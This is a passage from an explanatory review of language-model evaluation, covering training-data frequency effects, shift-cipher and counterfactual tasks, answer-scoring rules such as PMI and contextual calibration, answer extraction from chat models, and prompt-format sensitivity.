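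Li and Flanigan searched chat models' fine-tuning data for examples of the test tasks. They also looked for task contamination by comparing each model's performance on datasets released before and after its developers collected its training data. The models, which included the GPT-3 series, did better on the older datasets, even after allowing for differences in difficulty. On classification tasks too new to have contaminated the training data, they rarely showed a statistically significant improvement over always choosing the most common label.

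This suggests that many early "zero-shot" scores were zero-shot only in the sense that the model saw no examples at test time. But release dates are a crude measure. A model may have trained on examples of sentiment classification before a new sentiment dataset came out, and its training text may include an old dataset's test items as well as examples of the task. Counting the task examples and test items in the training text is more informative, but it requires a model whose training text is public.

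### Common and rare numbers

GPT-J was trained on the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted how often each whole number appears in the Pile and then gave GPT-J questions such as "What is 24 times 18?" The first number was below 100 and the second was between 1 and 50. They averaged the accuracy for each first number, then subtracted the average for the rarest tenth of those numbers from the average for the most common tenth. The gaps below are these differences in percentage points.

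| Solved examples in the prompt | Multiplication: accuracy | Multiplication: gap | Addition: accuracy | Addition: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4% | 18.0 | 1.6% | 8.4 |
| 2 | 35.9% | 77.6 | 88.2% | 16.8 |
| 16 | 40.9% | 73.3 | 88.6% | 16.4 |

The gaps of more than 70 points all come from few-shot prompts. The zero-shot gap is smaller, mainly because GPT-J got almost nothing right without examples. Adding two solved sums to the prompt raised its addition accuracy from 1.6% to 88.2%. Two examples can't teach addition, so the zero-shot score doesn't measure whether GPT-J could add.

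Razeghi and colleagues don't claim that frequency causes the gap, and common numbers may simply be easier to multiply. They tend to be small or round, and 10 × 37 is easier than 87 × 37. Each tenth contains only about ten numbers, so a few easy ones would change its average accuracy a lot. Neighbouring numbers are a fairer comparison, and GPT-J's accuracy still differed by more than 20 points between 23 and 24. The rarer numbers are rare only relative to the others, since even they appear in the Pile millions of times.

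The accuracy gap between common and rare numbers disappeared in one task, converting decades to years, which only requires putting a zero on the end of the number. With eight examples in the prompt, the model was right 99.6% of the time, whether the number was common or rare. So a model can show no frequency effect once it has mastered a rule, at least when the rule is this simple.

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, tracked the multiplication gap during training. Pythia is a family of base models trained on the same public text in the same order. The team saved copies of each model during training, so they could compare its accuracy at each point with how often each number had appeared in the training text by then.

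| Training steps | 160 million parameters, 4 examples | 2.8 billion, zero-shot | 2.8 billion, 4 examples | 12 billion, zero-shot | 12 billion, 4 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 8.8 | 12.6 | 5.4 | 13.2 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 10.8 | 34.4 | 20.2 | 47.0 |
| 143,000 (end) | 8.6 | 4.0 | 66.0 | 42.2 | 75.6 |

Biderman and colleagues describe a sudden change after step 65,000 in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. But for the largest model, the gap seems to widen fairly steadily from the start.

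A small gap in accuracy between common and rare numbers is not evidence of general skill. The smallest models have small gaps because they get nearly everything wrong. A model that learns to multiply common numbers before rare ones must pass through a stage where the gap is large, and training stopped before anyone could see whether the gap would close.

*Pythia* also reports an experiment that changed the training data. The team took a copy saved shortly before the end of training and repeated the last 7% with masculine pronouns replaced with feminine ones. On a test of which pronouns go with which occupations, the model with 6.9 billion parameters switched from favouring stereotypical answers to favouring the opposite. This is direct evidence that word frequencies affect answers, though the test covered word associations, not calculation.

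Recall of facts inevitably depends to some extent on how often they appear in the training data, since no general method will reveal which instrument Miles Davis played. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found that for some relations, a single linear transformation turns the model's vector for a musician into its vector for the right instrument. The transformation works for most musicians, even though the researchers fitted it on only eight. Such transformations reliably appeared once the pairs in a relation had occurred together in the training data about 1,000 times on average for a model with 7 billion parameters, and about 4,000 times for one with 1 billion, regardless of when in training this happened. Frequent exposure seems to help a model form a rule covering the whole relation, so a frequency effect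 is not always a sign of rote learning.

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao et al., 2024) reports a similar pattern in image-text models, which learn to match pictures with captions. The models' zero-shot accuracy on a concept rose roughly with the logarithm of how often the concept appeared in training. If going from 1,000 examples to 10,000 adds ten points, adding another ten means going from 10,000 to 100,000. These models don't predict text, so the result may not carry over to language models.

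### Two versions of the same task

Comparing tasks that need the same steps is a better way to deal with differences in difficulty. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) did this with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?" Decoding works the same way for all 25 possible shifts, but people use some more often than others. Internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, Julius Caesar used 3, and 1 is the natural choice for explaining the idea.

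GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences correctly when the letters were shifted by 1, 76% when they were shifted by 3, and at least half when they were shifted by 13. It scored below 3% with every other shift. GPT-3.5 decoded 21% with a shift of 13 and none with any other shift. This pattern suggests that GPT-4 had not learned to count back through the alphabet, since that method would work for a shift of 2 as well as for shifts of 1 and 3.

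McCoy and colleagues found the same pattern in other pairs of tasks:

| Common version | GPT-4 | Rare version | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 3 | 76% | Decode a shift of 2 | 2% |
| Join the first letters of some words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort in reverse | 32% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
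| Put a sentence into Pig Latin | 39% | The same with "-uv" in place of "-ay" | 13% |

The common calculation in the fourth row converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. For sorting, web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but it mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 scored 82% when sorting numbers in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so sorting backwards isn't a problem in itself. Tokenization also doesn't explain the failures with letters very well, because GPT-4 could spell 99.9% of a sample of words that it processes as single tokens.

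The cipher prompts described the task, named the shift and included one solved example, so these aren't zero-shot results. This help makes the model's failures more striking.

### Why a likely answer is easier to get right

GPT-4 also did better when the correct answer was likely text. On a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, it decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of improbable strings such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Each coded message has exactly one correct decoding, so the probability of the sentence should not affect accuracy.

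McCoy and colleagues explain this using Bayes' rule. The probability of an output given the coded message is proportional to

p(message | output) × p(output)

where p(output) is how likely the output is as a piece of text. For a perfect decoder, p(message | output) is zero for every wrong sentence, and p(output) makes no difference. An imperfect decoder leaves some room for wrong sentences, and then their likelihood as text counts in their favour.

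In an invented example, the decoding gives the right sentence a weight of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, but the wrong one is 20 times as likely to appear in ordinary text. Multiplying each weight by the sentence's relative likelihood gives 0.9 and 2, so the right sentence has a probability of only 31%. If better decoding changes the weights to 0.99 and 0.01, the products are 0.99 and 0.2, and the probability rises to 83%. Better decoding therefore reduces the effect of how likely each sentence is, but only perfect decoding removes it. GPT-4 made an error that looks like this when it decoded a sentence about someone called "Annathon" as one about "Annabeth", a name it had surely seen more often.

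The same team repeated some of these tests in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), using o1, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. Most of the differences between common and rare versions of a task disappeared. o1 scored 100% when forming acronyms from first letters and 99.9% when using second letters.

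o1 still showed traces of the old pattern. It decoded 92% of the most likely sentences but 47% of the least likely. When the sorting task was made harder by using only words beginning with "i", o1 was again clearly better at alphabetical than at reverse order. It also used far more reasoning tokens for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, although its accuracy was almost the same. One version of a task can therefore be harder for a model even when its accuracy is near 100%.

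Writing out the steps seems to account for much of the improvement. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper that uses ciphers as test material, gives an example in which GPT-4o listed every letter substitution and decoded a message correctly, but wrote only the answer when asked to encode a message and got it wrong. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method that automatically writes instructions for a model. These instructions raised cipher scores most on uncommon shifts, possibly because they spelled out what to do on passing the end of the alphabet. So some of the failures on rare shifts were failures of elicitation, meaning that the models could carry out the procedure if something made them go through it.

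McCoy and colleagues claim only that rare tasks are harder for language models than common ones, not that the models can't do them. Prompting the rare and common versions of a task in the same way is enough to test this claim, even if a better prompt would raise both scores.

### Changing the rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) kept the task but changed an assumption behind it, producing what they call counterfactual tasks. One is addition in base 9, where a column carries over at nine instead of ten. The sum 27 + 15 is 42 in base 10 but 43 in base 9, because 7 + 5 makes one nine with three left over, so one writes 3 and carries 1. Anyone who understands carrying can do this after a short explanation, while someone who has only memorised base-10 sums will answer 42.

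The eleven tasks also include running programs in a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, and judging whether chess openings are legal with the knights and bishops swapped. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2, and the prompts contained no solved examples.

A model might fail such a task only because it ignored the new rule, so Wu and colleagues also asked a simpler question about each rule, such as which number comes next in base 9. A model that answers this correctly but gets the sums wrong has understood the rule but failed to apply it.

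The models did better than chance on most of the changed tasks, but consistently worse than on the ordinary versions. Wu and colleagues reasonably conclude that the models have some general skill and also rely on procedures that work only under the usual assumptions. The drop alone doesn't show how much of each there is, because people who can add are also slower and less accurate in base 9. The shift ciphers are stronger evidence of narrow learning, because a shift of 2 is no harder than a shift of 3 for a person who has practised neither.

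Base 9 arithmetic isn't new to the models. Wu and colleagues say they don't guarantee that a changed task is absent from the training data, only that it departs from the usual case.

### Arithmetic without zero

Researchers have to control a model's training to be sure that something is new to it. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 on web text from which they had removed almost all digits and mathematical symbols. They then trained the models on 10,000 problems such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. None of these problems had zero as a term or as the whole answer, though the symbol "0" appeared in answers such as 10. The test problems all involved zero, for example 3 − 3 = 0.

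None of the models learned to handle zero, whether or not they were pretrained on web text. Two open models with a billion parameters also failed. When Zeng and colleagues added 64 problems with zero to the training set, the model pretrained on web text solved more than 60% of the test problems, and with 1,024 it solved more than 90%. Models without that pretraining needed about twice as many examples to do equally well. Knowledge of language helped, even though the web text contained almost no arithmetic.

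The failure is less surprising given that, in the main experiment, the models went through the 10,000 problems about 320 times and never saw an answer that began with "0". Next-token training lowers the probability of anything that never occurs in a given position, so the models were in effect learning that an answer can't start with "0". When the researchers held out other digits instead, the middle ones were easiest and nine was about as hard as zero. In base 8, zero and seven were the hardest. This suggests that the models can fill in a gap between familiar digits but have trouble at the ends of the range, whatever the digit means.

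The experiment also provides little evidence about prompting. Zeng and colleagues call the added problems "few-shot" examples, but they were training data that changed the models' weights, and the models went through them about 160 times. The experiment does show that training on hundreds of examples can enable a very small model to do what it couldn't do without them.

### Evidence of more general skill

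A model that does better on inputs common in its training data may still have a general skill. GPT-J was right on 88% of additions with two examples in the prompt, and the 17-point gap between common and rare numbers suggests that it got most sums with rare numbers right too. GPT-4 decoded 13% of the scrambled sentences and o1 decoded 47%. The researchers had generated these nonsense sentences by computer, so neither model could have decoded them from memory. Both must have had some procedure that worked on new text, even if it was unreliable.

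The best recent evidence comes from unpublished problems. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 research calculations in theoretical physics from specialists and gave them to five AI agents, which are language models with software that lets them use tools. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Every answer was a number or list of numbers that an agent couldn't plausibly guess. The agents could all write and run programs, and each attempted the problems once with web search and once without.

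| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Several of GPT-6 Astra's answers looked wrong at first but were correct. When the specialists checked, they found errors in their own solutions.

Many of the problems were variations on published work. In one, the agent had to calculate the Page time, a quantity in black hole physics. A 2020 paper included a similar calculation for five-dimensional spacetime, but the problem was set in four dimensions. With web search, both Gemini and GLM used the paper's formulas without adapting them. Astra adapted them correctly. Wu and colleagues tested for the same kind of error, in which a model carries a procedure over from the usual case to one where it doesn't apply.

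Familiar material still matters a good deal. Scores hardly changed without web search, although several of the problems depend on detailed formulas from the literature that the prompts didn't supply. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised much of that literature. Their result therefore gives some support to both sides, because the models recalled known methods and applied them accurately to cases they hadn't seen.

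Chandra and colleagues can't rule out leaks entirely, because some of the specialists had used AI tools while working out their solutions. They also say that none of the problems needed a new theory or much originality. But they point to open problems in mathematics that AI agents have solved, including the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. No training text could have contained solutions to these, so it is no longer tenable to claim that language models of this kind only recite.

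### Which stage of training deserves the credit

These results don't show that next-token prediction produced the abilities. Current models have had much more training since then, and the physics agents could also write out long workings and run programs. Chandra and colleagues' comparison removes only the web search. A short program decodes a shift of 2 as easily as a shift of 3, so an agent that writes such a program may show no frequency effect even if its underlying model still has one. McCoy and colleagues had suggested this remedy.

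Reinforcement learning also makes a task's frequency on the web a less reliable guide to how much a model has trained on it. A developer can generate any number of base-9 sums or unusual ciphers for training, so a task that is rare in web text may be common in a model's training. If a new model does well on such a task, that could be because it generalises better or because the task was common in its training.

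The same caution applies to failures. McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 after the models had been instruction-tuned. They plausibly attribute the results to next-token prediction because it makes up most of a model's training, but they leave the effects of instruction tuning for later work. The evidence from GPT-J and Pythia is easier to interpret because these are base models with public training data, but they are small by current standards and much worse at arithmetic than the systems people now use. Testing what next-token training contributes to a model like GPT-6 Astra would require giving the same problems to its base version, with prompts that suit a base model, and searching its training data for similar problems.

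## From word probabilities to an answer

A low zero-shot score may be the fault of the scoring rule, because two sensible rules can get different answers from the same probabilities.

### Three kinds of scoring rule

The simplest rule compares the probabilities of single words, such as "excellent" and "horrible" for a film review. In *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) call these "label words" and the mapping from them back to labels a "verbaliser". When the prompt for a multiple-choice test lists the options, the label words are the letters A, B, C and D.

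Another rule is to compare the probabilities of whole answers. The tester places each option after the question and multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, or equivalently adds their logarithms. The prompt usually doesn't list the options, so the model scores each one without seeing the others. Each extra token multiplies the product by a number below one, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. Testers often compensate by dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens or characters, which is called length normalisation.

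The third approach is to let the model write a response and then extract the answer, for instance by searching for the words "the answer is" followed by a letter.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, discuss a question from a test called CommonsenseQA: "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?" The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. With some invented probabilities, the rules for comparing whole answers give these scores, with the winner in bold:

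| Option | Tokens | Characters | Probability | Log-probability | Per token | Per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee cup | 2 | 10 | 0.00005 | −9.90 | −4.95 | −0.99 |
| Whirlpool bath | 3 | 14 | 0.0001 | −9.21 | −3.07 | **−0.66** |
| Cup | 1 | 3 | 0.006 | **−5.12** | −5.12 | −1.71 |
| Puddle | 2 | 6 | 0.004 | −5.52 | **−2.76** | −0.92 |

The unadjusted rule picks the cup, dividing by the number of tokens picks the puddle, and dividing by the number of characters picks the whirlpool bath, which is correct. But dividing by characters works here largely because "whirlpool bath" is long, and it would favor a long wrong option in the same way. If the model writes freely, it may well answer "a bathtub", which is sensible but not on the list.

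Real models show the same instability. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024) compared scoring methods on questions about what speakers mean, and found that the same model could give different answers to a question depending on the scoring method.

### Surface form competition

The whirlpool bath does badly in the table partly because the same idea has more common names. If the model gives "bathtub" a probability of 30% and "a bathtub" 20%, only 50% remains for all other answers. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition. A model may be very likely to produce a correct answer in some wording, yet give the listed wording a lower probability than a wrong option with a common name.

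Their remedy is to ask how much the question raises each option's probability. The score is

p(answer | question) / p(answer | neutral context)

where the neutral context is a short piece of text that suits the task but omits the question. For CommonsenseQA they used "? the answer is:". Continuing the invented example:

| Option | After the question | After the neutral context | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
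| Coffee cup | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| Whirlpool bath | 0.0001 | 0.000002 | **50** |
| Cup | 0.006 | 0.003 | 2 |
| Puddle | 0.004 | 0.0005 | 8 |

The logarithm of this ratio is a form of pointwise mutual information, or PMI. By Bayes' rule, ranking options by the ratio is the same as ranking them by how probable each one makes the question. Two good answers can both make the question likely, so they no longer take probability from each other.

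The method needs no labelled data and leaves the model unchanged. These are some of the zero-shot accuracies for the largest GPT-3:

| Test | Unadjusted | Averaged per token | Divided by neutral context |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2% | 82.8% | 89.2% |
| ARC Challenge | 40.2% | 43.2% | 45.5% |
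| ARC Easy | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

Division was the best rule, or tied for best, on most of the 16 test sets at every size of GPT-2 and GPT-3. It makes sense that it fails on HellaSwag. GPT-2 wrote that test's wrong endings, and many are odd in themselves, so an ending's own probability helps to identify them. Dividing by that probability removes this information.

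It is less certain that surface form competition explains the gains. Holtzman and colleagues tested this on COPA by swapping causes and effects. In an example about a bar closing, they measured how probable the closing was given "it was crowded" and given "it was 3 AM", instead of how probable each reason was given the closing. Only one string is then scored, so it has nothing to compete with. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30 AM" made the original answer roughly 50 times less probable, but hardly changed the probability of the closing.

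They conclude that competition is the main reason the unadjusted rule does worse. But swapping raised that rule's accuracy for only four of the eight models, and lowered it from 85.2% to 83.6% for the largest GPT-3. Awkward wording in the swapped questions may have hidden a benefit. Still, the results are weaker than one would expect if competition were the main problem.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competition can't change the answer when the total probability off the list is smaller than the gap between the top two options. If those options have 60% and 25%, at most 15% is left for everything off the list. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of the runner-up, it would reach only 40%. In the whirlpool bath example, about 99% of the probability is off the list, so competition could easily decide the answer. As the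 title indicates, though, moving probability onto the listed options doesn't reliably make a model more accurate.

### Contextual calibration

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) apply a similar division to label words. They found that GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt's solved examples, came near the end of the prompt, or were common words in its training data.

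Biases towards frequent and recent labels arise only in few-shot prompts, which contain labelled examples. After three positive reviews followed by a negative one, the version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters called nearly 90% of new reviews negative. The bias towards common words also affects zero-shot prompts. On DBPedia, which has 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

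To measure the combined bias, Zhao and colleagues keep the prompt but replace the text to be labelled with a neutral input such as "N/A". With one two-example prompt, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive, when it should have been 50%. They then divide each label's probability for the real text by its probability for the neutral input. An invented example shows how this can change the answer:

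| Label | Probability for the review | Probability for "N/A" | Ratio | Rescaled to sum to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.86 | 39% |
| Negative | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.33 | 61% |

The model gives "positive" a higher probability after "N/A" than after the review, so calibration changes the review's label from positive to negative. With two labels, the correction only moves the threshold, so here a review counts as positive only if the model originally gave "positive" a probability above 0.7. This assumes that any preference for one label after "N/A" is a mistake. If 70% of the reviews really are positive, the preference is useful information and calibration removes it.

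Zhao and colleagues report results with and without examples. These are for the largest GPT-3, and the four-shot figures are averages over five sets of examples:

| Test | Zero-shot | Zero-shot, calibrated | Four-shot | Four-shot, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topics) | 43.9% | 73.9% | 61.0% | 85.9% |
| TREC (question types) | 47.4% | 57.4% | 60.2% | 69.7% |
| CB (inference) | 30.4% | 48.2% | 45.2% | 60.7% |
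| RTE (inference) | 57.8% | 57.8% | 58.7% | 60.4% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 71.6% | 75.8% | 93.6% | 94.3% |
| DBPedia (topics) | 22.0% | 59.7% | 84.6% | 86.9% |
| **Average** | **45.5%** | **62.1%** | **67.2%** | **76.3%** |

The method is best known for improving few-shot prompts, but its average gain on these tests was larger for zero-shot prompts, at 16.6 points compared with 9.1. GPT-3's uncalibrated score of 22.0% on DBPedia evidently greatly understated how well it could tell the topics apart.

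The effect of calibration depends on the neutral input. In a separate zero-shot comparison on AG News, calibration raised accuracy from 48.5% to 57.3% with "abc", to 64.5% with "N/A", and to 66.5% with an average over three neutral inputs. For tasks that compare two texts, "N/A" may not be neutral. *Batch Calibration* (2023) found that if both the question and the answer are "N/A", the model tends to predict a match, presumably because the two strings are identical. Dividing by the resulting probability of a match adds a bias against matches.

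### Looking beyond the next token

Calibrated scores still depend only on the probabilities for the next token, where a label word may be unlikely for grammatical reasons. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Next Token*, give the example of a prompt ending in "It is a", which strongly favours "tree", while "It is an" favours "insect". A model might also write "so" or "very" before a label word.

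One could instead calculate the probability that the label word appears a little later. Suppose a model continues a review with "so" 40% of the time and "very" 60% of the time, and that "good" follows "so" 20% of the time and "very" 50% of the time. The probability that the second token is "good" is then 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.38. The exact calculation soon becomes impractical, because skipping two tokens with GPT-2's vocabulary means summing over about 2.5 billion combinations.

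Qian and colleagues approximate the sum by filling the gap with placeholders. They append repeated copies of the token that Llama 2 reserves for unknown text to the prompt, then read the label words' probabilities at these later positions. A transformer makes a prediction at every position in a single run, so this takes little more computation than reading the next token. Generating text until a label appeared took between 26 and 47 runs on average, depending on the dataset.

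They tested the method zero-shot on seven classification datasets, with over 30 prompts for each. These are the average accuracies:

| Scoring rule | Llama 2, 13 billion | Llama 2, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | 56.5% | 53.3% |
| Next token, calibrated with "N/A" | 58.5% | 56.3% |
| Next token, calibrated with an empty string | 62.2% | 55.8% |
| Multi-token scoring | 68.7% | 67.5% |

Accuracy also varied less between prompts, which Qian and colleagues take as evidence that next-token scoring causes much of the variation. The standard deviation fell from 10.2 to 0.9 points for the smaller model, but only from 9.0 to 6.0 for the larger.

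The gains are large, but nobody trained Llama 2 to treat placeholders as words it hasn't seen yet, so the approximation may not work on other models. Even the two Llama models needed different versions of the method. The smaller model also did about as well with no prompt, scoring 80.3% on AG News against 80.5% with written prompts. This suggests that the method mainly measures which label word goes with a text. That is enough to sort news by topic, but not to do a task that has to be explained in an instruction.

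### Letters or whole answers

For multiple-choice tests, the best rule depends on the model. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) compared two formats on 15 base models, with five solved examples per test. The model either chose a letter from the options listed in the prompt or scored each whole answer without seeing the list.

On ARC Challenge, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with whole answers. The eight weakest models scored near chance with letters but above chance with whole answers. To use letters, a model has to match its choice to a label, and it seems to learn this during training. One model with 7 billion parameters stayed at chance with letters on MMLU, a test of many academic subjects, until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, though it had been above chance with whole answers long before then.

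A model that scores at chance with letters may therefore be able to answer the questions, but not in that format. Scoring whole answers doesn't work for "none of the above", because the prompt leaves out the other options. Gu and colleagues recommend running both formats and reporting the better score.

They also compared ways to adjust whole-answer scores. For all 15 models, dividing by the number of characters worked best on HellaSwag, and dividing by the answer's probability in a neutral context worked best on OpenBookQA. This fits what Holtzman and colleagues had found with GPT-3, so the right correction seems to depend more on the test than on the model.

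Reports of scores often omit these choices. Two sources reported Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters at 60.2% and 78.6% on ARC Challenge, both with 25 examples, because one used whole answers and the other used letters. Even a space can matter, since most tokenizers treat "A" at the start of a line as a different token from "A" after a space. *Mind the Gap* (2025) notes that studies differ in how they handle this space.

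The choice can also change which model looks best. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, ranked six small Norwegian base models in two ways, both with five examples. The rankings disagreed on 12 of the 15 pairs of models (Kendall's τ = −0.6), and the model ranked first in one was last in the other. The two evaluations also combined scores across tests differently, so the scoring rule may not account for the whole reversal.

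Some findings do hold across rules. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that models are biased towards well-known wrong options whether the tester compares letters or whole answers.

### When a chat model writes something else

Chat models often begin a response with "Sure" or a remark about the question, so the most probable letter at the first position may not be the answer they eventually give. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared that letter with the written answer on MMLU, using zero-shot prompts that asked for a single letter.

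| Chat model | Questions where the answers differed | Accuracy of written answer | Accuracy of first-token letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

The two scoring methods can give similar accuracy but disagree on many questions. Mixtral scored almost the same under both, but its answers differed on one question in eleven. The smallest Llama model refused every question in the section on moral scenarios, so its written answers scored zero there, while the first-token rule still assigned it a letter each time. The first-token rule may reveal something about what the model knows, but a user would get the written response.

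Most testers now score chat models on their written answers, partly because some models don't provide token probabilities. *MORABLES* (2025) notes that these were unavailable for Claude 3.5 and Gemini Flash 2.0, among others. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) used whole-answer probabilities for open models and written answers for closed ones, so gaps between open and closed models in its results could partly reflect the different scoring methods.

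Evaluators still need a rule for extracting the answer from what a model writes. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied five such rules to the output of models that reason at length before answering. With a strict rule that looked for phrases such as "answer is X", the Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters beat those with 14 and 32 billion. With a rule that allowed more variations of the phrase, the smallest of the three fell behind both others. In one response, a model gave the text of the right option without its letter. A rule that took the last single capital letter extracted "C", which was a unit of measurement in the answer.

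Jo and colleagues suggest giving the model its own reasoning back, followed by "Answer:", and comparing the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters. Kojima and colleagues' two-stage prompt worked in much the same way. Jo and colleagues' method raised scores by 1.2 to 5.0 points over the best extraction rule for each model, and ranked the Qwen3 models in order of size. In a sample of cases where the two methods disagreed, people who read the reasoning sided with the new method far more often. But the method requires an extra run of the model, and the new answer sometimes contradicts the one the model had written.

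Another option is to have a second language model read the response. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini extract the answer letter, with text patterns as a fallback. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) removes the options, so the model answers in its own words and another model judges whether the response matches a reference answer. "A bathtub" could then be marked correct, if the judge accepts it as a match for "whirlpool bath".

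## How answers change when the prompt is reworded

Two testers who use the same model, questions and scoring rule can get different results if they word the prompt differently. Prompt sensitivity is a change in a model's answers or scores when the prompt changes in form but not in meaning. In 2023 and 2024, researchers reported very large effects on scores, though rigid scoring probably accounts for some of them. More recent models have fairly stable average scores, but their answers to individual questions are much less stable.

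### Format, instruction and question

A tester can reword a prompt at three levels:

- **Format.** "Passage: … Answer: …" becomes "PASSAGE … ANSWER …", or the options go from A, B, C to 1, 2, 3.
- **Instruction.** "Write a word that doesn't contain the letter l" becomes "Give me a word without an l in it".
- **Question.** "Who painted the Mona Lisa?" becomes "Which artist was responsible for the Mona Lisa?"

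A new format or instruction applies to every question in a test, so it can raise or lower the overall score. Rewording the questions changes each one differently, and the gains and losses tend to cancel out.

It isn't always clear whether two wordings mean the same thing. In *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, Wahle (2025) defines paraphrases as two units of language with the same meaning but possibly different words and structures. "We met at the club" and "We met at the nightclub" fit this definition only if the club is a nightclub. Experimenters therefore have to check their paraphrases, since an accidental change of meaning would look like prompt sensitivity.

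### A stable score with unstable answers

Suppose a model answers five questions, each in its original wording and in three paraphrases. (The results are invented.)

| Question | Original | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| 2 | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 3 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 4 | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
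| 5 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| **Accuracy** | **60%** | **60%** | **60%** | **60%** |

The accuracy spread is the difference between the best and worst accuracy over a set of equivalent prompts. Here it is zero, so a tester who looked only at the scores would conclude that wording makes no difference. Other measures give a different picture:

| Measure | Questions that count | Result |
|---|---|---|
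| Right on at least one wording | All five | 100% |
| Right on every wording | 1 | 20% |
| Conflict rate: both right and wrong answers | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 80% |
| Mismatch rate: the most common result differs from the original one | 3, 4 | 40% |
| Flip rate: right originally, but usually wrong | 3, out of the three right originally | 33% |

A model that got questions 1, 2 and 3 right under every wording would also score 60% in each column. But it would get 60% of the questions right under at least one wording and the same 60% right under all of them, and its other three figures would be zero.

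### Formatting and the 76-point spread

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues measured the effect of formatting alone. They wrote a grammar that generates equivalent formats by changing capitals, spacing, the punctuation between a label and its text, and the numbering of options. They tested 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks in ten randomly chosen formats each, keeping the instruction, the solved examples and their order the same.

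Running every format on every question would take a lot of computation, so the program FormatSpread tries the formats on small batches of questions and gives more batches to those that seem likely to score best. It then repeats the process to find the worst format. This gives an estimate of the spread, the gap between the best and worst scores, without access to the model's weights.

The median spread between equivalent prompt formats was 7.5 points across the models and numbers of examples tested. A fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every test of Llama 2. The largest spread was 76 points, for Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. For GPT-3.5, the median was 6.4 points and the maximum was 56.

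The 76-point figure is the most extreme result from many combinations of model and task, so the median is a better guide to what a tester should expect. But the median also depends on the number of formats tried, because adding formats can widen the gap between the best and worst scores but can't narrow it. The prompts also contained one or more solved examples, so these aren't zero-shot results.

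Formatting can change which of two models looks better. In tests of the Llama 2 models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, when one model led by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least two points in a different format. In about three quarters of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so testers can't solve the problem by agreeing on one good format.

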